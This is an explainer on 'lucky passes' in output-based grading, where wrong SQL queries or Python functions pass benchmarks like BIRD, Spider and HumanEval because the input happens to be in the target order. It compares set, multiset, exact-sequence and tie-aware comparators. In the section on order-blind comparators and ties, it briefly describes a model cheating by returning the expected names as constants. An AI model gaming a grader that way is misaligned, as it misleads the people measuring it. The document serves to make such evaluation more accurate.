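# Lucky passes in output-based grading: correct-looking results that come from the original order of the input

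## What a lucky pass is

Output-based grading judges code by what it returns. A grader runs a model's program or database query on fixed data and compares the result with an answer that the test's makers trust, without reading the code. The method is standard in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language of most relational databases. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's main measure, execution accuracy, as counting a query correct if its result matches that of one reference query.

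The task states in words what the code should do. The fixture is the fixed data set on which the test runs. The reference answer is the query, program or output that the benchmark treats as correct; many papers call it "gold". The comparator is the part of the grader that decides whether two outputs count as equal, and its decision gives the verdict. Write $D$ for the fixture, $Q$ for the reference query, $P$ for the model's query and $C$ for the comparator. Then

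$$\text{verdict}(P) = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } C(P(D),\, Q(D)) \text{ holds} \\ \text{fail} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The formula uses a single database, $D$, but people want to know whether $P$ would answer the question on any database with the same tables and columns. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, call two queries semantically equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database, and point out that no algorithm can decide this in general. Graders therefore test on one database, or a few, and can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong solution that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct solution that it rejects.

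Zhong and colleagues illustrate the false positive with a table of two people, Alice aged 35 and Bob aged 37, and the question of who is above 34. The correct query returns both people, but so does a query with no age filter. If Alice is 20 instead, the two queries return different results. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) illustrates the false negative with the task of retrieving all products in no particular order. The reference output happens to be sorted by product number, so a comparator that checks positions rejects a correct query that returns the same rows in a different order.

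In both definitions, "correct" means correct by the task, which is not always the same as correct by the reference answer. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. The reference query for the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level had a filter that did not do what its author intended. It was right by luck on BIRD's own database, where it returned the same birth date, 1989-08-28, as a model's query without that mistake.

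### The players example

A table named `players` has two columns, and someone filled it in this order:

| name | score |
|---|---|
| Ana | 91 |
| Ben | 84 |
| Chen | 77 |
| Dara | 60 |
| Eli | 52 |

The task is to list the names from highest to lowest score. The reference answer is `SELECT name FROM players ORDER BY score DESC`. A model submits `SELECT name FROM players`, which doesn't use the scores and has no `ORDER BY`, the SQL clause that sorts a result. Both queries return Ana, Ben, Chen, Dara, Eli. The comparator checks the lists position by position and finds no difference, so the wrong query passes.

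Suppose that the same person had typed in the same five rows starting with Dara:

| Query | Rows entered Ana, Ben, Chen, Dara, Eli | Rows entered Dara, Ana, Eli, Chen, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| With `ORDER BY score DESC` | Ana, Ben, Chen, Dara, Eli | Ana, Ben, Chen, Dara, Eli |
| Without ORDER BY | Ana, Ben, Chen, Dara, Eli | Dara, Ana, Eli, Chen, Ben |
| Verdict on the query without ORDER BY | pass | fail |

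A lucky pass occurs when a grader marks a wrong solution correct because the input was already in the target order. The target order is the order the task requires for its results, here from highest score to lowest. In other tasks, it is the order the data must be in for a later step to work correctly, as when a program takes the first row to be the winner. The physical order is the order in which a database engine or language runtime happens to deliver items when the code doesn't specify an order. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses "lucky pass" for a working patch that a coding agent reached by a poor process, such as blind retries. Here the term covers only wrong solutions that pass because of the order of their input.

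The model's query is a do-nothing solution, meaning a program that returns its input unchanged or a query without its sorting clause. This isn't specific to SQL, since a Python function that should sort a list of players but returns it unchanged will pass and fail on exactly the same data as the query.

In the Alice and Bob case, someone had to change a fact about Alice to expose the missing age filter, but here nobody's score changed between the two columns above. In SQL the two tables have the same contents, because a table has no order of its own. According to the PostgreSQL manual page *Sorting Rows*, a query without a sort step returns rows in an unspecified order, which depends on how the engine scans and joins the tables and on the order on disk. Hipp (2019), who created SQLite, told users that a plain SELECT on a table currently returns rows in the order of their internal row numbers,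 with no guarantee that it always will. The result of the model's query therefore depends on how the rows are stored as well as on the contents of the fixture, and whoever wrote the test may never have thought of storage as part of it.

### Coincidental correctness

A lucky pass is a form of coincidental correctness, the software testing term for a faulty program producing the right output even though the test exercised the fault. Pei and colleagues apply the term to flawed SQL queries whose results match the reference result.

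Saying exactly what went right by accident takes some vocabulary. Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of course slides from the University of Virginia, separates three things that people usually lump together as bugs. A fault is a defect in the source code. An error is an incorrect internal state that the fault produces when it runs. A failure is incorrect behaviour that someone outside the program can observe. Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, list the conditions under which a fault becomes a failure:

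1. Reachability: the test reaches the faulty place in the program.
2. Infection: the program's state becomes wrong right after that.
3. Propagation: the wrong state makes some of the output wrong.

Abou Assi and colleagues call coincidental correctness weak when a test reaches the fault but the program's state stays right. Their example is a function for the median of three numbers in which one line copies y where it should copy x. On the input 3, 3, 5 the line runs, but x and y are both 3, so the state is still right. Coincidental correctness is strong when the state goes wrong but the output is still right. Praphamontripong gives the example of a function that should count the zeros in an array but starts from the second element. On the array 4, 6, 0 it returns the correct count of 1 because the element it skipped was not a zero. On 0, 4, 6 it misses the zero and returns 0.

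The players query is hard to classify because its fault is something missing. No part of `SELECT name FROM players` is wrong, so there is no faulty line for a test to reach. Abou Assi and colleagues had the same problem with real bugs. For the 395 bugs in Defects4J, a collection from six Java libraries, they wrote code that reports whether a test reached the fault and whether the program's state had become wrong. In one bug from a mathematics library, the programmers had left out a final assignment that sets the first element of a result to an arctangent. The researchers put their checks where the fix later inserted this line, and compared the element's actual value with the value the line would have written.

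The same approach works for a missing sort. The relevant point is after the engine has collected the rows and before it returns them. Every run reaches that point, so the first condition holds. The second condition, infection, holds only if the list of rows at that point differs from the list the sort would have produced. With the original fixture it does not differ, because the rows are already in order, so the lucky pass is a weak case. With Dara's row in front, the list is wrong at that point, no later step repairs it, and the query fails the test.

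A forgotten sort can also give a strong case if a later step discards most of the order. Suppose the task is to name the top scorer and the model writes `SELECT name FROM players LIMIT 1`, which returns whichever row comes first. If the rows are stored as Ana, Eli, Dara, Chen, Ben, the list is in the wrong order but the answer, Ana, is right. This is still a lucky pass because the later step depends only on which row is first, and that row happened to have the highest score.

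Researchers define "coincidental correctness" differently, which matters when searching the literature. Feyzi and Parsa (2018), in *Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness*, include both forms. Abou Assi and colleagues note that most authors mean only the strong form. Under that definition, the original players case would not qualify.

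Both forms are common in ordinary test suites. Across the 395 bugs, Abou Assi and colleagues counted 930 failing tests, 35,466 strong cases and 56,274 weak ones. One library, Closure, accounts for most of these, and each of its tests exercises far more of the program than tests in the other libraries do. Without Closure, the ratio of strong cases to failing tests drops from 38 to about 7, and the ratio of weak cases from about 60 to 8. These are counts of individual tests, though, and every bug in Defects4J has at least one test that catches it. A grader with one fixture has no second test to catch the bug, so a single coincidence is enough for a faulty program to pass.

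### Order-blind comparators, ties and cheating

Several other kinds of pass on the players task are easy to mistake for a lucky one. Two changes to the fixture help tell them apart: entering the same rows in another order, and keeping the rows in place but giving the players new scores that change the ranking.

| Submitted query and comparator | Original fixture | Same rows, other order | New ranking |
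|---|---|---|---|
| No ORDER BY; comparator checks order (lucky pass) | pass | fail | fail |
| No ORDER BY; comparator ignores order | pass | pass | pass |
| `ORDER BY score DESC` with tied scores; comparator allows for ties | pass | pass | pass |
| The five names as constants; comparator checks order | pass | pass | fail |
| `ORDER BY name`; comparator checks order | pass | pass | fail |

An order-blind comparator treats two results as equal whenever they contain the same rows. Klopfenstein and colleagues formalise BIRD's check as a comparison of two sets of rows, so it is order-blind. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) describes ignoring order as a standard relaxation, and a reasonable one, because SQL guarantees no row order unless the query has an ORDER BY. On the players task, however, such a comparator accepts the five names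 in any order, even with the lowest score first. The output may be plainly wrong, but it passes without luck because the comparator doesn't check the order.

Testing theory covers this with a fourth condition, revealability, which requires the test to observe some of the incorrect part of the result. *Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) gives the example of a subscription account in which a fault switches off the customer's membership. The test passes because it checks only the wallet balance and whether the account could be charged. The paper also reports measurements of all four conditions on more than 40,000 mutants from ten open-source projects. A mutant is a correct program with one fault added deliberately to check whether tests detect it. Once a state had gone wrong, it stayed wrong to the end of the test in 84.9% to 92.6% of cases, and even then the test did not always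 fail. An auditor needs to tell the two problems apart because they need different repairs. A lucky pass is a failure of infection, and different data will expose it. An order-blind comparator needs replacing, because no reordering of the data will help.

A tie exists when two or more items have equal sort keys and the task doesn't specify their relative order. If Chen had scored 84 like Ben, the two could appear in either order between Ana and Dara. The correct query could return either order, and the physical order of the rows might well decide which. An auditor who reorders the rows and sees the output change has therefore not yet found a fault. *ABISS* (2026), an evaluation of text-to-SQL systems, groups rows that tie on every sort key into blocks. The blocks must follow the order of the reference, but the rows within a block may come in any order. *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap* (2026)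 uses the same rule. The query without ORDER BY still fails under this rule when Dara's row comes first.

Cheating is deliberate, which a lucky pass need not be. A model cheats if it finds the expected output and writes a query that returns those five names as constants, which would match whatever order the rows were in. The hard case is a model that noticed the scores in the table already fell from top to bottom and left out the ORDER BY for that reason. Its query and output are identical to those of a model that simply forgot the clause, so output-based grading cannot tell the two apart. Distinguishing them would require a record of how the model worked.

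The query in the last row of the table, `ORDER BY name`, passes whatever the physical order of the rows, because the names in this fixture happen to run alphabetically from the best player to the worst. This is a false positive and a case of coincidental correctness, but it is not a lucky pass, because the query sorted the rows, though by the wrong column. An auditor who only reorders the rows will miss the error, and needs to test with new scores to catch it.

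## Specifying the order and comparing outputs

Reordering a fixture's rows exposes a missing sort only if the comparator checks order. Whether it should check order depends on the task, so a test author has to determine what order, if any, the task requires before choosing a comparator or shuffling the rows.

The players task is to list the names from highest to lowest score. This specifies a sort key (the score) and a direction (highest first), but not how to order players with the same score or where to put a player without a recorded score. In an ascending sort, SQLite puts missing values first and PostgreSQL puts them last, so the software in *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap*, which renders one query plan for several database engines, has to force SQLite's order when it generates queries for PostgreSQL.

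A task can handle ties in several ways. It can leave the order of tied players open, so that more than one output is correct. It can specify a second sort key, such as alphabetical order by name, which leaves a single correct output. It can ask for tied players in the order in which their rows arrived, which programmers call a stable sort, but then shuffling the rows can change the correct output. A top-three task can also ask for everyone who ties for third place.

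A query can also pass by luck when the task requires a second sort key. The rows of `players` are already in alphabetical order, so if Chen and Dara tie, a query that sorts by score alone may well return Chen first and produce the correct output without the second key.

The wording of the question is a better source for these decisions than the reference answer. *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap* classifies questions rather than reference queries because a reference query sometimes leaves out something the question asks for. References are also fairly often wrong. Annotators for *ABISS* judged 83.1% of a sample of its reference queries correct. In *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, Pourreza and Rafiei (2023) examined 102 questions from the Spider benchmark and judged only 67.3% of the references correct. They had picked questions that two systems had both failed, so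 the error rate in their sample is higher than in Spider as a whole.

### Four ways to compare two results

Write the reference result as a list of rows $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and the model's result as $p_1, \dots, p_m$. Graders for ordered tasks use one of four comparisons:

- Set comparison passes if every row that occurs in one list also occurs in the other, $\{p_1, \dots, p_m\} = \{r_1, \dots, r_n\}$. It ignores both the order and the number of copies.
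- Multiset comparison passes if every row occurs equally often in both lists. It ignores the order but counts copies.
- Exact-sequence comparison passes if $m = n$ and $p_i = r_i$ at every position $i$.
- Tie-aware comparison first divides the positions $1, \dots, n$ into blocks, where a block is a run of neighbouring reference rows with equal sort keys. It passes if $m = n$ and, within each block, the model's rows and the reference rows are the same multiset.

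From strictest to loosest, the comparisons are exact-sequence, tie-aware, multiset and set, and an output that passes one also passes every looser one. If no two rows tie, every block holds one position, and tie-aware comparison is the same as exact-sequence comparison. If the task has no sort key, the whole result is one block, and tie-aware comparison is the same as multiset comparison.

The players task returns names only, so a tie-aware comparator can't read the scores from the output. It has to get them separately, usually by running a second query derived from the reference.

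Here are the verdicts on the original players table, where no two scores are equal:

| Comparison | With ORDER BY | Without ORDER BY, Ana's row stored first | Without ORDER BY, Dara's row stored first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set | pass | pass | pass |
| Multiset | pass | pass | pass |
| Exact sequence | pass | pass | fail |
| Tie-aware | pass | pass | fail |

The middle column contains only passes, and a better comparator would not change that. When Ana's row comes first, the query without ORDER BY returns exactly what the reference returns, so any rule that failed the query would also have to fail the reference. A comparator can produce a fail only in the right-hand column, and set and multiset comparison can't do that either.

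### When Chen and Dara tie

Now change Dara's score from 60 to 77, the same as Chen's, and leave the order of ties open. The full list has two acceptable outputs:

- Ana, Ben, Chen, Dara, Eli
- Ana, Ben, Dara, Chen, Eli

The top three also has two:

- Ana, Ben, Chen
- Ana, Ben, Dara

In the full list, the tie affects only the order of Chen and Dara, but in the top three it determines which of them appears, because `LIMIT 3` cuts the result off after the third row, between the two tied rows. In general, if $g$ tied rows are candidates for the last $s$ places, there are $g!/(g-s)!$ ways to fill those places. For example, with ten players on 77 behind Ana and Ben, a top-three task would have ten correct answers.

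Suppose the reference query happens to return Chen before Dara. The last column below adds a cutoff rule that lets any row tied with the last reference row take its place.

| Task | Model's output | Correct? | Set or multiset | Exact sequence | Tie-aware | Tie-aware, with a rule for the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | Ana, Ben, Chen, Dara, Eli | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
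| Full list | Ana, Ben, Dara, Chen, Eli | yes | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Full list | Ana, Ben, Chen, Eli, Dara | no | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Top three | Ana, Ben, Chen | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Top three | Ana, Ben, Dara | yes | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Top three | Ben, Ana, Chen | no | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Set comparison makes both kinds of error on the top-three task. It accepts Ben ahead of Ana and rejects Dara in third place. Ignoring order therefore doesn't protect against ties when the query has a LIMIT.

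The tie also shows where sets and multisets differ. If the task is to list the scores from highest to lowest, the correct query returns 91, 84, 77, 77, 52. A query with `DISTINCT`, the keyword that removes duplicates, returns 91, 84, 77, 52. The two results are equal as sets but not as multisets.

### The rules of BIRD and Spider

BIRD uses set comparison. In the copy of its evaluation script that comes with *MAG-SQL* (Xie, Wu and Zhou, 2024), a text-to-SQL system, the comparison is a single line, `set(predicted_res) == set(ground_truth_res)`. Column order still matters because each row is a tuple, and a programmer commented above that line that the script should allow other column orders.

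On the full players list, then, a query without ORDER BY passes BIRD's check in any physical order.

The exception is a query with a LIMIT. If the reference is `SELECT name FROM players ORDER BY score DESC LIMIT 3` and the model writes `SELECT name FROM players LIMIT 3`, both return Ana, Ben and Chen from the original fixture. With Dara's row first, the model's query fails because it returns a different set: Dara, Ana and Eli. So BIRD's check allows lucky passes, and an auditor should look for them among questions that ask for a top few or a single best item.

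Spider's test suite instead uses the text of the reference query to decide whether order matters. The GitHub user vejvarm (2024) published a copy of the code, extended to other query languages, that contains the line `order_matters = "order by" in g_str.lower()`, where `g_str` is that text. If it contains "order by", the two results must match position by position. Otherwise the code compares them as multisets. In both cases it tries different column orders. By default it first deletes DISTINCT from both queries, so it would not distinguish the two score queries above.

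The players reference contains ORDER BY, so under Spider's rule the model's unsorted query is a true lucky pass.

Because the rule is a text search, it can misfire. If the question asks for a ranking but whoever wrote the reference forgot the ORDER BY, the order doesn't count. The search also finds an ORDER BY inside a subquery. Take this reference, which returns every player who has the highest score:

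`SELECT name FROM players WHERE score = (SELECT score FROM players ORDER BY score DESC LIMIT 1)`

The outer query doesn't sort, so two joint winners may come back in either order, but the code accepts only the order that the reference happened to produce. According to a comment in vejvarm's copy, queries often use ORDER BY to find a maximum or minimum, and this is mostly harmless because such results usually have only one row. That is right about the comparator, since one row has only one order, but a missing sort can still put the wrong player in that row.

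### How often ties matter

Spider's rule doesn't account for ties, so it can reject a correct answer. Two queries can both sort correctly by score but put Chen and Dara, who are tied, in different orders, for instance because one query joins another table first. SQL allows both results, but an exact-sequence rule accepts only the one that matches the reference. Whether a correct query passes then depends on the physical order of the rows, as a lucky pass does.

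Pourreza and Rafiei counted the reference queries in three benchmarks that could return different rows or orders because of a tie. They found 18% in the training sets and between 20% and 23% in the development sets, the questions that researchers use to compare systems while building them. The counts for the development sets are as follows (Spider-DK is a variant of Spider whose questions need some domain knowledge):

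| Development set | LIMIT 1 | LIMIT above 1 | GROUP BY | ORDER BY | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 255 | 42 | 20 | 4 | 321 (20.86%) |
| Spider | 171 | 10 | 51 | 2 | 234 (22.63%) |
| Spider-DK | 94 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 128 (23.85%) |

Most of the cases involve LIMIT 1, such as when a question asks for the student with the highest grade average and two students share it. In the GROUP BY cases, the query returns a column that has several values per group. One Spider query groups by country and returns a single language for each, although some countries have several. The ORDER BY cases combine DISTINCT with a sort on a column that the query doesn't return. For example, a query lists distinct district names by city area, but one name may belong to several cities with different areas, so its place in the list is undefined.

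These figures count queries whose form allows a tie, whether or not the data contain one. To estimate the effect on grading, Pourreza and Rafiei rewrote the LIMIT 1 queries to return all tied rows, repaired the GROUP BY queries, and graded the revised references against the originals. They left queries with larger limits unchanged because those were hard to rewrite. In total, they revised 16% to 20% of the queries in each development set. If ties never occurred in the data, every revised query should still have passed. The revised references scored 92.3% on Spider, 95% on Spider-DK and 96.87% on BIRD, so they failed on about 80 of Spider's 1,034 questions and about 48 of BIRD's 1,534.

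Ties affect fewer queries than they could, probably because many test databases contain no tie where it would matter, as Pourreza and Rafiei also suspect. This is somewhat reassuring about existing scores, but new data generated for a fixture can introduce ties that the old data didn't have.

### Three protocols from 2026

*UNIQL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides reference queries in 16 SQL dialects for the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. It replaces BIRD's set comparison with exact-sequence comparison for queries with explicit ordering, such as an ORDER BY, and with multiset comparison for the rest. This rejects results in the wrong order when the query specifies one, but makes no allowance for ties.

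Gao and colleagues used the rule both to check their translated references and to grade models. During construction, two human annotators reviewed each rejected translation and could see when two engines had merely broken a tie differently. A model's answer gets no such review. They defend the strict rule for grading by pointing out that both queries run on the same engine. That removes differences between engines, but as Pourreza and Rafiei note, the order of tied rows can also vary between two queries. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that two queries may give the same result on the current database while expressing different conditions. This is what happens in a lucky pass, and their rule can't detect it.

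*ABISS* uses the tie-aware comparison defined above only when the reference query has an ORDER BY at its top level, so a sort inside a subquery doesn't trigger it. For some reference queries, such as those with DISTINCT or `SELECT *`, the program can't read the sort keys from the query, so it looks for them among the columns of the result. If they aren't there, it treats every row as its own block, which means the rows must match the reference sequence exactly.

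For ties at a LIMIT, ABISS removes the question. While building the benchmark, the program discards any reference query whose LIMIT cuts through rows that tie on every key, so the top-three task with Dara on 77 would never have entered it. The paper lists cases that this filter misses:

- ties in the ORDER BY of a window function, which computes a value such as a rank across neighbouring rows
- a column outside any aggregate next to a GROUP BY, or next to a tied minimum or maximum
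- a LIMIT inside a subquery, or in a query whose sort keys the program can't read

In each of these cases, SQLite consistently picks one result, but nothing specifies which one, so ABISS may occasionally reject a correct answer.

DF-Match, the comparator in *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap*, keeps such questions and tries to work out every acceptable answer. A language model first labels each question by whether it asks for an order and whether it fixes the number of rows. The program then derives two extra queries from the reference. For the top-three task they would be:

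| Extra query | Result with Dara on 77 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT score FROM players ORDER BY score DESC` | 91, 84, 77, 77, 52 | the third and fourth positions form a tie group |
| `SELECT name FROM players WHERE score = 77` | Chen, Dara | either may stand at the cut |

However, the published pseudocode checks the rows at the cut only when a question asks for an order without fixing the number of rows. The paper's example of a fixed number is a list of the top three clients by spending, so the rule, taken literally, would still reject Ana, Ben, Dara.

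For questions without a fixed number of rows, the comparator shortens the model's output to the length of the reference. The paper includes "Which client spent the most?" among these questions. If "Who has the highest score?" were treated the same way, `SELECT name FROM players` would pass on the original fixture, because the query returns five names and the comparator would keep only the first, Ana. BIRD's set comparison would have rejected the five-name output.

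The paper stresses that if the language model labels an ordered question as unordered, DF-Match ignores the order and can accept a wrong answer. On 103 questions that the researchers labelled by hand, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on ordered and on unordered questions) was 93.4% for order and 99.5% for the number of rows. The model labelled 86.6% of BIRD's questions as unordered, so only about one in seven needs an order check.

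The evidence that DF-Match improves on BIRD's check is good but narrow. Two of the paper's authors judged 103 answers on which the two comparators disagreed, with one person judging each answer, and sided with DF-Match on 99. In another test, the researchers converted BIRD's reference queries into query plans and back into SQLite, which should leave the results unchanged. The results matched for 83.1% of the queries under BIRD's check and 97.1% under DF-Match. The paper attributes the gap to ties at the cutoff and to the row order of grouped results. But BIRD's set comparison ignores row order, so some of the gap may come from DF-Match's tolerance for rearranged columns and tiny numerical differences.

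The paper also argues that DF-Match never produces a false positive if the label is correct, so its accuracy is a lower bound on the true accuracy. But its proof sketch covers only results, showing that the comparator won't accept a wrong list of rows. In a lucky pass, a wrong query returns the right list of rows, so DF-Match accepts it, and the lower bound doesn't hold for the share of correct queries. The human study couldn't have revealed this because BIRD's check and DF-Match both accept a lucky pass on a full list, so it never appears among their disagreements.

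### Choosing a comparator

1. Decide from the wording of the question whether order affects the answer. If it doesn't, compare multisets, or sets if duplicates don't matter either. A query that sorts without being asked then passes as well.
2. If order matters, write down the keys, the direction, the place of missing values and the rule for ties. Check that the reference query follows all of them.
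3. Look for ties on those keys in every version of the data that the test will use. If there are none, or if the task specifies how to break them, use exact-sequence comparison.
4. If ties remain open and the task wants the full list, use tie-aware comparison, with the keys taken from the reference side.
5. If a LIMIT cuts through tied rows, change a value so that the tie no longer crosses the cut. Where the data must stay as they are, accept every row that ties at the cut.
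6. If the answer is a single row, any of the four comparisons will do, and only the order of the input can expose a missing sort.

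## Where an accidental order comes from and which settings disturb it

Rerunning a query is a poor way to find a missing sort. SQL guarantees no row order without an ORDER BY. But according to SQLite's manual page *PRAGMA Statements*, the order of such results stays the same between runs, and many applications mistakenly come to depend on it. The unsorted players query therefore keeps passing until someone changes the data, the table's keys and indexes, or the version of SQLite.

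Other engines return rows in a less regular order. DuckDB, an analytical engine, splits its work across processor threads. According to its documentation, threads, compilers, operating systems and hardware can all change the order of a result. A `UNION` of two rows, A and B, may return them in either order on repeated runs.

PostgreSQL's developers disagree about how far to trust a stable order. In *Make select_views regression test output deterministic* (2026), Bryan Green proposed adding ORDER BY to one of PostgreSQL's own tests. Tom Lane, a long-standing PostgreSQL developer, was disinclined to accept the patch because Green had shown no unstable output and decades of experience suggested the order was stable. Lane conceded that the test might cause trouble with a different storage method for tables. Borisov had reported such a case in *Fortify float4 and float8 regression tests by ordering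 test results*, where the test of the float8 number type returned its rows in a different order on a table that an extension stored differently. Lane's argument makes sense for testing PostgreSQL on its usual storage, but in a grader the same stability lets a lucky pass keep recurring.

### How an engine stores and reads rows

Most SQLite tables have a unique integer key for each row, called the rowid, and SQLite's *Query Planning* describes the rows as always being in ascending rowid order. When inserts don't specify rowids, SQLite usually numbers the rows from 1 as they arrive, so a scan returns them in insertion order. The `players` table in the earlier examples works this way, which is why inserting Dara's row first exposed the missing sort.

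A column declared as `INTEGER PRIMARY KEY` takes the place of the hidden rowid. Suppose the table has such an `id` column, from 1 for Ana to 5 for Eli, and someone shuffles the inserts:

```sql
CREATE TABLE players (id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY, name TEXT, score INTEGER);
INSERT INTO players VALUES
  (4, 'Dara', 60), (1, 'Ana', 91), (5, 'Eli', 52),
  (3, 'Chen', 77), (2, 'Ben', 84);
SELECT name FROM players;
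```

Shuffling the INSERT statements doesn't change the result, which is still Ana, Ben, Chen, Dara, Eli. SQLite stores rows in id order, whatever order they arrive in, and a full scan reads them from the lowest id to the highest. An auditor who sees the unsorted query pass again after the shuffle might wrongly conclude that the first pass wasn't luck. To change the row order, the auditor has to give the players new ids and update every table that refers to them.

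Other declarations behave differently:

| Key of `players` in SQLite | A scan of the table follows | Do shuffled inserts change it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | hidden rowid, usually insertion order | yes |
| `id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY`, ids fixed in the data | id | no |
| `name TEXT PRIMARY KEY` | hidden rowid | yes |
| `name TEXT PRIMARY KEY`, table declared `WITHOUT ROWID` | name | no |

*TIL SQLites WITHOUT ROWID* (Congdon, 2025) explains that a WITHOUT ROWID table physically stores its rows in primary-key order, and the last row follows from this. In an ordinary table with a text primary key, SQLite stores the rows by rowid and builds a separate index on the text.

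An index is a sorted copy of some of a table's columns. If it contains every column a query needs, making it a "covering index" for that query, the engine can read the index instead of the table. Hipp recalls that applications broke when a new version of SQLite began to read an index on `x` for `SELECT x FROM MyTable`, probably because the index was smaller than the table. Values that had come out in rowid order now came out in index order.

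The same change can create a lucky pass. If `players` gets a dozen more columns and an index on `(score DESC, name)`, SQLite may answer `SELECT name FROM players` from the index, which runs from the highest score to the lowest. The query then returns the target order without an `ORDER BY`, however the rows are stored and even after the scores change. A benchmark maintainer who adds an index only for speed could turn a fail into a pass.

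In one case, no test data can expose a missing `ORDER BY`. Hipp points out that SQLite produces exactly the same bytecode, its internal program for a query, for `SELECT * FROM MyTable` with or without `ORDER BY rowid`. If the task is to list players by their integer id, the two queries run the same program on every fixture, and only a different engine, version or setting can make their results differ.

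PostgreSQL doesn't keep its tables in key order. In *The Order of Data*, the blogger binaryigor shows five accounts with random identifiers that PostgreSQL returned from acc-a to acc-e, apparently in the order they were inserted. Random identifiers therefore don't prevent an accidental order in PostgreSQL.

Updates disturb the order. In *Default ordering option* (Champier, 2019), a thread on a PostgreSQL mailing list, Adrian Klaver inserted rows for a dog, a cat and a fish, then changed the dog's row. An unsorted query returned the cat, the fish and the changed row, in that order. Ian Barwick added that updating a column to its existing value should have the same effect.

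Cyril Champier, who started the thread, worked on the tests of the medical booking company Doctolib. One production query looked up a patient by last name and took the first row, on the assumption that the name was unique. The test passed 99% of the time, so the team dismissed its failures as flaky, meaning they came and went without a code change. In fact the failures revealed a real bug, and the test passed only because the expected row happened to come first. Champier tried shuffling the whole test database with updates, but this doubled the test suite's running time.

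### Order inside the query

A query's own steps can also leave its result sorted. The manual page jOOQ's *SQL*, from a Java library for writing database queries, lists several forms that tend to look sorted without any guarantee. On the players task, they include these:

- A sort in a subquery, as in `SELECT name FROM (SELECT name FROM players ORDER BY score DESC)`. Most engines will probably keep the inner order, but nothing obliges them to.
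- A ranking column, as in `SELECT name, row_number() OVER (ORDER BY score DESC) FROM players`. The engine needs the sorted order to number the rows and may return them in that order.
- A GROUP BY. If the engine groups by sorting, the groups come out in order, but if it groups by hashing, which scatters rows into numbered slots, they need not.

Shuffling the fixture doesn't help with the first two, because the engine sorts the new rows again. Unlike the unsorted players query, these queries do specify the right order somewhere. A GROUP BY is more like the HumanEval case below, because the query may never specify the order the task requires.

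### Order that comes with the data

Identifiers often rise with time. If a shop numbers its orders as they come in, the oldest order has the lowest id. When `id` is the integer primary key, an unsorted SQLite scan lists these orders from oldest to newest. A query therefore passes if it omits a required `ORDER BY order_date`, but fails if it omits a required `ORDER BY order_date DESC`. This makes a pass more suspect on tasks that ask for the oldest record, or for events in the order they happened, than on tasks that ask for the newest. A single back-dated order is enough to break the pattern if the question covers it.

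Exported files are often already sorted by an earlier program. A league table downloaded from a website, for example, usually has the winner on top. If someone loads it into a database table without a key, the ranking becomes the insertion order. If a Python program reads the file into a list, the list keeps the file's order. No database setting or repeated run will change that order, so the auditor has to rewrite the file with its rows in a different order.

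For an SQLite table, a short query checks whether the stored rows already have the target order:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM (
  SELECT score, lag(score) OVER (ORDER BY rowid) AS previous
  FROM players
) WHERE score > previous;
```

The code counts the places where a score is higher than the score stored just before it. The count for the original table is 0, so the rows already run from highest to lowest. If the rows are stored as Dara, Ana, Eli, Chen, Ben, the count is 3. An ascending task needs the opposite comparison in the last line.

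The check for accidental order needs the same filters as the task, because a large table may be out of order as a whole while the four rows that a question selects happen to be in order. If the task has a LIMIT, even a high count of out-of-order rows doesn't rule out a lucky pass, because only the first few stored rows matter.

The auditor should also look at the query plan, because the check uses the table's order but the engine may read an index. SQLite's `EXPLAIN QUERY PLAN` command prints a line for each table that a query reads. According to SQLite's documentation, SCAN in such a line can mean a pass through the table or a pass through all rows in the order of an index. If the engine uses an index, the line includes its name, and the auditor can compare the order given by the index's columns with the task.

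### HumanEval problem 58

Language runtimes have physical orders too. Problem 58 of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python programming tasks, asks for the unique elements common to two lists, in sorted order. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows an answer by ChatGPT that finds and sorts the common elements, then converts the sorted list to a set in its return statement. A Python set removes duplicates but doesn't preserve order, so the conversion loses the sorted order.

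The answer still passed HumanEval's tests. Liu and colleagues extended the benchmark with many generated inputs and found that the answer failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

The explanation lies in how CPython, the standard version of Python, stores a set. It computes a number for each element, called a hash, and uses it to choose a slot in a table. According to *Ordering python sets*, a thread on a Python mailing list, the hash of an integer is the integer itself, and a new set has eight slots. An integer $v$ therefore goes to slot

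$$\text{slot}(v) = v \bmod 8.$$

Reading the set means walking through the slots from 0 to 7:

| Common elements | Slots | Order out of the set | Required order | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | pass |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | pass |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 0, 1 | 8, 1, 6 | 1, 6, 8 | fail |

The first two rows come from HumanEval's original tests. Their common elements are all below 8, so each one goes in the slot with its own number, and the set looks sorted. In the added test, 8 wraps around to slot 0 and comes out first.

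Reordering the lists would not have caught the fault, because the values 2, 3 and 4 go to the same slots in any order, much as the players with fixed ids go to the same places in an SQLite table. Insertion order matters only when two values belong in the same slot. In the mailing-list thread's example, 0 and 8 both belong in slot 0, so whichever is inserted second goes elsewhere, and the set comes out as 0, 8 or as 8, 0.

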